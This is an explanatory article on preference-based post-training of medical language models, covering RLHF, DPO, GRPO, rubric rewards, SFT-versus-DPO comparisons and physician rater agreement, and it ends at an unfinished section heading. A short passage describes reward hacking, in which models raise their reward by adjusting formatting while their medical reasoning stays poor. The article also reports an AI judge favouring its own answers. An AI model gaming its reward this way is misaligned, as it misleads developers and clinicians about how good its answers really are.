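# Preference-based post-training with expert judgement in medicine and other high-stakes fields

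## Where preference training fits in building a specialist model

Preference-based post-training usually comes after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. In this stage, developers train a language model on judgements of answers. A person or a program judges which of two answers to a question is better, or how good a single answer is, and training makes answers of the better kind more probable. This stage shapes much of the manner in which general-purpose chatbots respond. In medicine and other fields where a wrong answer can injure someone, developers have begun to use practitioners' judgements, hoping the model will learn what experienced clinicians notice in an answer but textbooks rarely spell out.

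### From predicting text to judging answers

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. This gives it broad knowledge but doesn't specifically train it to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, before any further training. The model correctly completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, but then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline in an online gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Developers of specialist models sometimes add continued pretraining, which applies the same process to text from the field. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites MedFound, whose developers used biomedical literature and real clinical data.

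In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes this as teaching the model to mimic, which is fair. SFT teaches format, vocabulary and instruction-following. It gives the model no direct information about bad answers, because the data contain none.

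Training on judgements supplies some of that information. Lambert divides it into preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer against a known correct one. He thinks preference fine-tuning mainly affects style and matches tastes that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability. That may be right for general assistants, but style and substance are harder to separate in a clinic, where a hedge or a warning can be the most important part of the answer.

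### One question, two answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used real questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema. A doctor said no, explaining that the condition usually results from a collapsed lung and is treated with a drainage tube between the ribs, while the surgery is an elective procedure for something else. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answered that the surgery might improve the condition but was not guaranteed to.

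GPT-3's answer sounds more careful than the other, but it is misleading. Subcutaneous emphysema is air trapped under the skin. Lung reduction surgery treats pulmonary emphysema, a chronic lung disease that has little in common with subcutaneous emphysema beyond the name.

SFT on the doctor's answer makes the doctor's wording more probable, but it doesn't directly target the hedge "it may help, but this is not guaranteed", which fits almost any treatment a patient could ask about. A preference pair is one question with two answers, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Training on the pair can make the hedge less probable as well as making the correction more probable. This is useful when a model says something it should have left out. *Decoding large language models for radiology* (Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where researchers used preference pairs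 to stop a report-writing model from inventing comparisons with earlier scans.

But a preference pair doesn't record how bad the losing answer was or why the doctor's answer won. The reason could be the correction, the mention of the drain, or simply that the answer was longer. Only a pattern across many pairs can settle which it was, and if the preferred answers are consistently longer, the model may just learn to write at length.

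### Turning choices into a reward

A training algorithm needs a number for how good an answer is, called the reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out how to get this number from comparisons. They showed contractors pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, asked which clip showed the better behaviour, and trained a neural network, called a reward model, to predict the choices. Its predictions then replaced human judgements in the rest of training, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did.

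The link between a choice and a number is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the chance for the higher-reward response to about 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the prediction. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win.

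The formula treats disagreement between raters as noise around one shared scale of quality. Christiano and colleagues loosened this slightly by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when the difference in quality is very large. *ProMedical* (2026), which proposes finer criteria for medical answers, argues that methods based on Bradley–Terry have trouble in clinical work because of unreliable raters and coarse feedback. If half the physicians prefer A because it is complete and half prefer B because it puts the emergency first, the model fits a near tie and doesn't capture their reasons.

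*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a general language model at OpenAI. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT, then ranked four to nine answers for each prompt. The team trained a reward model on the rankings and used reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) to adjust the language model to earn higher rewards. Raters preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

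A reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from, and a language model that drifts far enough will produce nonsense that scores well. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model, usually taken after SFT, called the reference model. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible answer. Training subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The divergence is the average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. For example, if there are only two possible answers and the reference model gives the doctor's answer 40% and the hedge 60%, a 50/50 policy has a divergence of 0.02 and a 90/10 policy has a divergence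 of 0.55.

### DPO and GRPO

RLHF in this form is laborious because it involves training several large models and generating fresh answers throughout. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that avoids most of this work by training the policy directly on the preference pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a KL penalty, each reward corresponds to one best policy, so a policy also implies a reward. An answer's implied reward depends on how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference model does. Each update in direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy generates no answers during training because the pairs are normally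 a fixed set collected beforehand.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) still has the model write answers and learn from their scores. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it for mathematics. The policy writes a group of answers to each question (64 in the paper's experiments), a scorer rates them all, and training makes the answers above the group's average more probable and those below it less so. That average replaces a second large network, which earlier methods trained only to estimate the expected score, but GRPO keeps the KL penalty. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% after SFT to 51.7% after GRPO. GRPO uses on-policy data, meaning answers written by the model in training, whereas the answers in DPO's pairs may come from another model or a person.

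### What a reward has to contain

GRPO works with any score, so its use in training a medical model doesn't show whether a clinician judged anything. *OpenMedReason* (2026), which trains a model on medical images and text, uses a verifiable reward that gives points for laying out the reasoning and answer in the required format, plus points for a correct answer, with no partial credit. *MedGuideX* (2026) comes closer to expert judgement. It uses clinical guidelines in the form of executable programs and rewards the model when its conclusion matches the program's output, so the judgement in the reward is that of whoever wrote the guideline.

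Most questions that patients ask have no single correct answer, so developers can grade responses with a rubric, a list of checkable criteria with points attached. A rubric for the emphysema question might give 8 points for stating that the surgery does not treat this condition, 5 for naming a collapsed lung as the usual cause, and minus 9 for suggesting that the surgery may help. An LLM judge, a language model used for grading, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Under this rubric, the doctor's answer would earn all 13 points and GPT-3's would earn minus 9. A reward built this way reflects expert judgement if experts wrote or corrected the criteria and the judge applies them as the experts would.

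HealthBench, the test that appears most often in this field, has the same design. OpenAI released it in 2025 after building it with 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Most of the conversations are synthetic, written by a language model from situations that physicians had listed (*Medmarks*, 2026). Each criterion is worth between minus 10 and plus 10 points. One conversation can score below zero, but the overall score is an average limited to between 0 and 100% (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations on which the leading models of the time scored under 32%.

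Training on any reward risks reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs*, warn of models that adjust their formatting to satisfy the rules while their medical logic stays poor.

### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned their model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. The choice of group hardly matters for a request to rewrite an email, but it matters more in medicine, because a patient choosing between two answers about chest pain often lacks the knowledge to judge which is better.

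Shekar and colleagues tested this with about 100 members of the public. Physicians had first sorted GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy. Participants judged the low-accuracy answers valid 87% of the time and doctors' answers valid 81% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-3 is out of date and the participants were only imagining themselves as patients, but a better model doesn't make lay raters better at judging accuracy. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay raters gave similarly favourable scores to answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. For ChatGPT, the answers that five physicians found more accurate and complete tended to be those that lay raters found harder to understand. Fifteen people are too few to establish much, but if the pattern holds, training on lay preferences would make answers easier to read and less accurate.

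In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of physicians' and users' preferences. They took 7,034 medical questions, each with two answers, from public collections of user preferences and had three physicians judge every pair. The physicians agreed with the users only 60 to 64% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

The physicians did not agree very well with one another either. They were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time on average. Ouyang's contractors agreed 73% of the time on everyday tasks. The case for using experts therefore rests on their knowledge and on the evidence that their choices differ systematically from those of users, rather than on their agreement with one another.

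Raw agreement can also be misleadingly high, because raters agree on some answers by chance. Suppose two physicians each label 100 answers, calling 90 safe and 10 unsafe, and they agree on 84. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 82 on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Lyu's physicians reached 0.47, which is usually called moderate.

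### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy, the share of answers a model gets right, also misleads when the cases that matter are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 patient messages are urgent. A model that flags no messages is 90% accurate but useless. A second model that flags 12 messages, 6 of them urgent, is also 90% accurate, with 6 false alarms and 4 misses. The F1 score distinguishes the two models by combining precision, the share of flagged messages that are urgent (6 of 12, or 0.5), with recall, the share of urgent messages that the model flags (6 of 10, or 0.6). F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which gives 0.55 for the second model. The first scores 0. Savage and colleagues report their triage results in F1, and *CLR-voyance* (2026) uses both F1 and kappa to compare LLM judges with clinicians' verdicts.

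Reliability is the broader question of whether a clinician can depend on the model from one case to the next. It includes giving the same advice when a patient words the question differently, not inventing facts, and keeping abilities the model had before. It also includes calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 diagnoses and 70 are correct, it is overconfident, even if 70% accuracy is good for the task.

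Preference training can improve one ability and damage another. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues' models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The same training lowered scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, until the researchers mixed some of the pretraining data back in.

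## Deciding whether supervised fine-tuning is enough

A preference stage takes computing time and often experts' time, and it can damage abilities the model already had, so a developer should first check whether a simpler option is good enough. The simplest is to use a general model as it is. The next simplest is to use only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. The most laborious is to add a preference stage after SFT.

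### General models against specialist ones

*Medmarks* compared 61 models on 30 medical tests. General models came first, with Gemini 3 Pro leading on questions with checkable answers and GPT-5.2 on open-ended ones. But most of the medical models did better than the general models they started from. For example, Google's MedGemma had a win rate (roughly, how often a model beats the others) of 0.50, compared with 0.46 for Gemma 3 27B, the general model it was built from.

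These results are compatible because medical training improves a given model, but starting from a stronger model often improves the result more. This also holds for small models. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma scored about 17% higher than its base model, but Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the best average score. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared models of the same size and found that MedGemma 4B answered 53.3% of questions correctly, 6.8 percentage points more than Gemma 3 4B. Giving the models relevant medical passages did not significantly help either one.

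Medical tuning can also make a model worse. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, with its general counterpart on two tests of medical jargon. UltraMedical did worse on both and was more overconfident about medical terms.

Two 2026 studies of finished products reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence, a clinical question-answering tool that many American physicians use. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare its answers blind with those of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate. In the other study,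 which Spichak (2026) describes in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat both OpenEvidence and a rival tool from UpToDate, and OpenEvidence demanded a retraction.

Neither study is conclusive. OpenEvidence ran the first study's survey, emailing 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% finished it. Its lead was smaller but persisted among physicians without an account and on questions from HealthBench. In the second study, Oermann's team used AI judges for 500 benchmark questions, then had 12 physicians grade answers to 100 real ones. Feng and colleagues point out that those real questions came from a hospital's ChatGPT system, while their own came from OpenEvidence. Each study therefore took its real questions from users of the kind of tool that won. OpenEvidence is also a whole product, with its own sources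 and engineering, so even an undisputed win wouldn't show that fine-tuning caused it.

A current general model is still the right baseline, and the developer should test it on questions from the clinic where the system will be used. The models in the two studies date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have appeared.

### How far SFT goes by itself

Hospitals often have a reason to train a smaller model, usually because patient records must stay on site. The smaller model can be less accurate. In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026), the best fine-tuned open model named at least one correct diagnosis in 74% of cases, compared with 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without fine-tuning.

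On narrower tasks, SFT can close the gap. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned to label brain haemorrhages in CT reports. It reached an F1 of 0.845, against 0.850 for GPT-4o, an old model that had labelled the training data. Training on real reports worked, but models trained on reports invented by GPT-4o never beat the untuned model, however many reports the researchers used.

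SFT alone can also teach longer tasks when a stronger model supplies the examples. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) recorded GPT-5.6 Sol searching health records to answer 3,000 questions, then trained a 35-billion-parameter open model to reproduce those searches, with no preference stage. The trained model scored 35.6 on new questions, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.8 and 4 points above Claude Opus 5, though it had the advantage of training on other questions from the same benchmark.

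### The main comparison of SFT and DPO in medicine

Savage and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a preference stage adds anything. They trained two open models, Llama3 8B and Mistral 7B v2 (Mistral2 below), with SFT, kept the version of each that did best on a development set, and trained it further with DPO. DPO reused the questions and preferred answers from SFT, so the rejected answers were the only new data.

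| Task | Training examples | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classification: urinary tract infection, or only white cells in the urine | 300 | Physician's diagnosis | The other diagnosis |
| Clinical reasoning: medical licensing questions, made open-ended | 4,095 | Correct exam answer | A random wrong option |
| Summarisation: a discharge note in two or three sentences | 4,500 | GPT-4's summary | Llama2's summary |
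| Triage: whether a patient's message is urgent, and whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply | 1,300 | One physician's label | The other label |

The rejected answers in the study's preference pairs were wrong labels, wrong exam options or the output of a weaker model. No expert compared two answers to make any of the pairs, so the study is evidence about DPO as a training method and only indirectly about expert preferences.

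The results below include p-values for the difference between SFT and DPO. Because the researchers ran several tests, they counted a result as significant only if p was below 0.01.

| Task and measure | Model | Base | SFT | SFT then DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classification (F1) | Llama3 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| | Mistral2 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 | >0.99 |
| Clinical reasoning (accuracy) | Llama3 | 7% | 28% | 36% | 0.003 |
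| | Mistral2 | 22% | 33% | 40% | 0.004 |
| Summarisation (score from 1 to 5) | Llama3 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | <0.001 |
| | Mistral2 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 | <0.001 |
| Triage: who replies (F1) | Llama3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | <0.001 |
| | Mistral2 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.66 | <0.001 |
| Triage: urgency (F1) | Llama3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | <0.001 |
| | Mistral2 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | >0.99 |

SFT nearly solved the classification task, and DPO did not improve on it. DPO improved both models' reasoning and summarisation, as well as three of the four triage results. SFT alone did not significantly change the triage results.

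The abstract doesn't quite match the results section. For deciding who should reply, Mistral2's F1 after SFT is 0.52 in the abstract and 0.58 in the results section. DPO's 0.66 is higher than both, so its gain over SFT is either 0.14 or 0.08. DPO also needs two to three times the computing resources of SFT according to the abstract, but two to four times according to the results section.

An earlier version of the study, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), included a fifth task that the published version omits. The models had to decide from three laboratory values which of three conditions was causing a patient's low sodium. Both models started at an F1 of 0.18. SFT didn't help, and DPO's best result, 0.27, was not a significant improvement. The three causes were equally common, so a model that always named the same one would score about 0.17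 if F1 is averaged over the causes. Neither method seems to have taught the models to interpret the laboratory values.

### Whether DPO teaches deeper comprehension

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple associations between words and answers, while DPO enables deeper comprehension because its training data also includes examples of wrong answers. Their results fit this idea, but they also fit explanations less favorable to DPO.

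The summarisation results are the weakest evidence. GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the results, so a model could raise its score by writing more like GPT-4 without understanding the notes any better. The gains were only 0.13 and 0.10 on a five-point scale. Feng and colleagues found that a newer model, GPT-5.5, was strongly biased towards its own answers, rating them much more favourably than physicians did.

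One physician, the study's first author, labelled all the triage messages. A model trained on his labels may learn where he draws the line between urgent and non-urgent, which is useful in his clinic but doesn't necessarily mean the model understands the messages. The 2024 version also reports sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity, the share of non-urgent messages the model correctly classified as non-urgent.

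| Urgency triage | Llama3 sensitivity | Llama3 specificity | Mistral2 sensitivity | Mistral2 specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 89% | 70% | 63% | 85% |
| SFT | 76% | 69% | 64% | 83% |
| SFT then DPO | 63% | 90% | 76% | 78% |

Llama3 went from missing 11% of urgent messages to missing 37%, while Mistral2 missed fewer than before, even though DPO had appeared to help Llama3 and not Mistral2. The F1 scores don't show this. With Llama3's recall of 0.63, its F1 for urgent messages can't exceed 0.77 even if precision is perfect, so the reported 0.91 must be an F1 for non-urgent messages or an average over both kinds. If sensitivity and specificity count equally, Llama3 did best with no training (averaging 79.5%, against 76.5% after DPO) and Mistral2 did best after DPO.

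The clinical reasoning results are the strongest evidence, because the correct answers came from an exam and physicians graded the models' replies, with two graders agreeing on 97.2% of them. The gains of 7 and 8 points are probably real, but their cause is less certain because the DPO models had more training than the SFT models, and no model received an equal amount of extra SFT. The researchers did train each SFT model until its validation error stopped improving, so more SFT might have added little. Checking whether extra training explains the gains takes few resources. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that read medical images, varied the number of passes through the data and concluded that extra training alone did not explain the gains from DPO.

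A more modest explanation is that rejected answers help when they show the model a mistake it actually makes. Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, tested this on dental notes. The models had to find 19 kinds of item, such as medications and allergies, a task closer to Savage's simple classification than to clinical reasoning. Yet SFT lowered the overall F1 in six of ten models, which typically began to extract too much. The researchers then built preference pairs from the SFT models' errors, with the dentists' annotation as preferred and the model's wrong output as rejected.

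DPO on these pairs improved four of the five models that received it. In the best, Qwen2.5-14B, SFT had raised recall from 0.76 to 0.90 but lowered precision from 0.80 to 0.62. DPO then raised precision to 0.95 and lowered recall to 0.79, for an F1 of 0.86. It seems to have corrected a tendency toward false positives more than it improved comprehension. That tendency may have come from the SFT data, in which a quarter of the sentences contained the item to be found, although in real notes the share could be below 1%. Chuang and colleagues didn't test whether SFT with more realistic proportions would have fixed the problem without DPO.

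In the fifth model, gemma-2-9b, F1 fell from 0.60 to 0.02 because the model stopped extracting almost anything. DPO also failed badly at filling gaps in computer code in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026). In that study, SFT on the preferred answers alone did as well as ORPO, which trains on both the preferred and rejected answers. Code completion is very different from medicine, but the result suggests that a model can learn from well-chosen examples much of what it would have learned from the rejected answers.

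### A wider margin with little gain in accuracy

Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *MedLLM*, measured more directly what DPO changes. They trained a medical model with 0.1 billion parameters, about a seventieth the size of Savage's, on multiple-choice questions. After SFT, they applied DPO to pairs that each combined the correct option with an incorrect one.

They then measured the margin, which is the log probability of the correct option minus that of an incorrect one. DPO increased the average margin 5.2 times, from 0.10 to 0.54, which means the correct option went from about 1.1 to about 1.7 times as likely as an incorrect one. Average accuracy over four tests rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%.

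This can happen because accuracy depends only on which option the model scores highest. Raising the correct option's score doesn't change accuracy if that option already ranks first, and may not be enough to put it first if it starts far behind. Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make but added little of the knowledge it lacked.

Even the small gain in accuracy is uncertain. Most of it came from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, where the results table shows a rise of 2.7 points but the text describes a slight fall. If the text is right, the average rose by less than 0.7 points. The model also answered only 28.1% of questions correctly on MedQA, the collection of licensing questions that Savage adapted, where guessing would give 25%. A model this small may have had too little medical knowledge for DPO to work with, so its results don't rule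 out larger gains in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. But they do show that a wider margin during training is poor evidence of a better model.

### Criteria for the choice

SFT is the natural choice when the answer is short and follows a rule someone can write down, as with the urinary infections. A preference stage is easier to justify when good answers vary and the SFT model keeps making a recognisable mistake, because the rejected answers can include that mistake. Reading a sample of the SFT model's errors is therefore a better guide than labelling the task "simple" or "complex". If the errors come from missing knowledge or an inability to handle numbers, the results from the sodium task and the 0.1-billion-parameter model give little reason to expect DPO to help.

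SFT may be enough if a developer needs only a label, but not if a clinician needs the model's reasoning to check it. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (2026), researchers used SFT to teach models to name diseases from radiology reports. A Llama model stopped giving usable reasons, and its score for recalling the relevant reasoning fell to zero on all three datasets. GRPO raised the score to between 0.57 and 0.80, well above its level before SFT. Another model, Phi3, kept its reasoning after SFT, and GRPO added nothing on one dataset.

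SFT may also be less reliable when real questions differ from the training data. On unfamiliar open-ended questions about medical images, *GRASP* (2026) reports 22.5% exact matches after SFT alone and 25.0% after reinforcement learning alone. Using both in sequence gave 24.9% and also recovered SFT's better fit to the familiar data.

SFT is usually the first choice when there are few examples. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which SFT performed better for the same annotation budget when data were scarce, and preference training caught up as the budget grew. The paper's own experiments, on general tasks such as mathematics and summarisation, used up to 15,000 examples. Results below 5,000 were too erratic to analyse, and all of Savage's training sets had fewer than 5,000 examples.

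Above 5,000, the exact split mattered little. On most tasks, 55 to 75% of the possible range of splits came within 10% of the best result. A good split for a small model usually worked for a larger one too, so a developer can save compute by testing several on a small model first. When reference answers already exist, the method used on the dental notes produces preference pairs without further expert work, but those pairs can't contain any judgement missing from the reference answers.

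Each step of DPO takes more computation than a step of SFT because the model processes two answers instead of one and the reference model scores both. On a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor, 1,000 steps on the classification task took Savage and colleagues 20 minutes with SFT and 50 minutes with DPO. For summarisation, the times were 50 and 160 minutes. Since DPO follows SFT, doing both took 3.5 to 4.2 times as long as SFT alone. DPO also has an extra setting, which controls how closely the policy stays to the reference model. They tried three values of this setting and four learning rates, giving up to 12 combinations for DPO and four for SFT.

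These costs are still small compared with the cost of expert labour. Wang and colleagues estimate that DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model costs about $0.0003 per example in computing, while human annotation costs $0.50 to $1.00 per example. At those rates, 5,000 pairs would cost $1.50 to train on and $2,500 to $5,000 to label, and physicians charge far more than ordinary annotators. Full training of a larger model takes much more hardware. In the 2024 version of their paper, Savage and colleagues put the training time for a 7-billion-parameter model at about 12 hours on one processor and estimated that a 70-billion-parameter model would need at least 16 processors.

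**Weighing errors.** A developer should decide which mistakes matter most before looking at an average score. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages, of which 100 are urgent. At the rates above, the untrained Llama3 would miss 11 urgent messages and raise 270 false alarms. After SFT and DPO, it would miss 37 and raise 90. The trained model would raise 180 fewer false alarms but miss 26 more urgent messages, which is about seven false alarms avoided for each additional miss. If missing an urgent message is worse than seven false alarms, the clinic should use the untrained model, even though its F1 is lower.

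## Collecting judgements from experts

*ClinAlign* gives the fullest medical account of how to collect expert judgements and turn them into training data. For each of 7,034 questions, Lyu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 draft a rubric based on the majority choice of three physicians. Physicians corrected the drafts, and the rubrics then supplied the reward for training.

### Whose judgement counts

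The physicians made the same choice as the original users on fewer than two-thirds of pairs, so the labels depend heavily on whom a developer asks. The effect on the finished model is less certain because Lyu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the users' choices.

Patients can judge some things better than physicians can, such as whether they understood an answer. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), experts gave physicians' answers 5 out of 5 for accuracy, style and precision. Patients gave the same answers 2.5 for trust, 2.1 for comprehension and 2.3 for emotional tone. The experts' scores didn't vary, which suggests that they treated the physicians' answers as the standard, so the size of the gap means little. It still makes sense to have physicians judge whether an answer is right and patients judge whether it is clear.

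Developers also have to check that their experts are qualified. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) verified American users of *MedArena*, a website where clinicians compare chatbots, through a professional network or their national provider number. For *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians through the freelance site Upwork. They checked credentials as well as they could, then ran two pilot rounds in which candidates had to explain any large disagreement with the others. Unlike a licence check, a pilot like this also shows which candidates read carefully.

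There is little evidence on whether matching cases to specialists improves judgements, though it seems obvious that it would. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found no effect on disagreement when physicians judged cases in their own specialty. They had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded, so they could easily have missed an effect. Agreement is also the wrong test of whether matching helps, because a cardiologist who spots an error that two generalists missed lowers agreement.

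### Which questions and answers to show

Lyu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to pick out 7,034 medical questions from 103,575 questions in public collections of chatbot comparisons. This is an easy way to get real questions, but they come from the public, and clinicians ask different ones. On MedArena, 357 clinicians entered their own questions and recorded 1,571 preferences. About a third of the questions were about medical facts and another third were about treatment, such as which oral antibiotics to prescribe when a pneumonia patient goes home. The rest were mostly diagnostic cases, explanations for patients and paperwork. About 20% of the conversations had more than one turn, which a collection of single questions misses.

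Questions also need enough detail for a physician to judge the answer. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. If physicians disagreed on 20% of well-specified cases, that would raise the figure to 39%. Uncertainty in the medicine itself had no measurable effect. A developer can therefore add missing details, such as age, pregnancy or kidney function, or leave them out deliberately and check whether the answer requests them. Most disagreement would remain either way, since missing information explained only about 3% of its variation.

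The choice of answers also affects how often physicians agree. In the same data, they almost always agreed about answers that nearly everyone passed and disagreed more often about borderline ones. This is partly circular, because the measure of quality came from the same physicians' marks, but a smaller effect remained after the researchers corrected for that. Pairs with an obvious winner will produce high agreement but show little about how physicians make harder choices.

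### What to ask

Clinicians who are asked only which of two answers is better have to pick one even when both are bad. Wu and colleagues let clinicians choose A, B, a tie or neither. One clinician commented that both models had misread a microscope image, one of them mistaking brain tissue for liver. A forced choice would have marked one of those answers as preferred, and training would have made it more probable.

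The comment box was optional, and clinicians filled it in for only 153 preferences, or 9.7%. About a third of these comments cited depth and detail, and about a fifth cited accuracy. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians value more than correctness. They may be right, but when both answers are accurate, clinicians have to choose between them on other grounds. The reasons also varied with the task. Clarity made up 60% of the reasons for questions about communicating with patients, while depth made up 75% for documentation. Requiring clinicians to choose from a short list of reasons would record a reason for every pair.

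Developers can also ask experts to rate different qualities separately. Bologna and colleagues had physicians rate 300 answers to real patients' questions, some written by physicians and some by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. The physicians rated each answer once as a whole and once by rating six sampled sentences individually. The table shows agreement in Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters acting by chance would use every category equally often. It tends to be higher than other kappas when most answers fall into one category. The sentence column has two values because the researchers combined the sentence ratings in two ways.

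| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevant to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

A physician can often check a single sentence against medical knowledge, but judging its relevance requires considering the rest of the answer. Risks are even harder to judge, because the physician has to notice what the answer leaves out.

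Rating by sentence also raised the physicians' correctness score from 0.78 out of 1 for whole answers to 0.99, while the models' answers scored above 0.9 both ways. The physicians had written less, and raters judging whole answers may have mistaken brevity for inaccuracy. They may also have been marking down real omissions, which they couldn't penalise when rating single sentences.

Each expert's confidence is also worth recording. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), clinicians were more confident, and agreed with each other more, when ranking answers for safety than when ranking the quality of the justification. A low-confidence vote on the justification should carry less weight than a confident vote on safety.

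### How many raters

Three is a common number because it prevents ties. Any two of Lyu's physicians agreed on about 70% of pairs. Suppose every pair has a right answer and physicians make mistakes independently. Two physicians who are each right with probability $p$ then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.70 when $p$ is about 0.82. The majority of three is right with probability

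$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.91$$

Using five physicians instead of three would raise the accuracy of the majority label to about 95%, but would take two-thirds more labour. On the same assumptions, a label from three physicians is right 99% of the time when they are unanimous and 82% of the time when they split two to one. A developer who keeps only the majority choice treats both kinds of label as equally certain.

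Asking a third physician only when the first two disagree gives the same majorities with fewer comparisons, because the third can't change the result when the first two agree. This would have saved Lyu and colleagues about 4,900 of their 21,102 comparisons, but they would no longer have known which labels were unanimous.

### Error and legitimate disagreement

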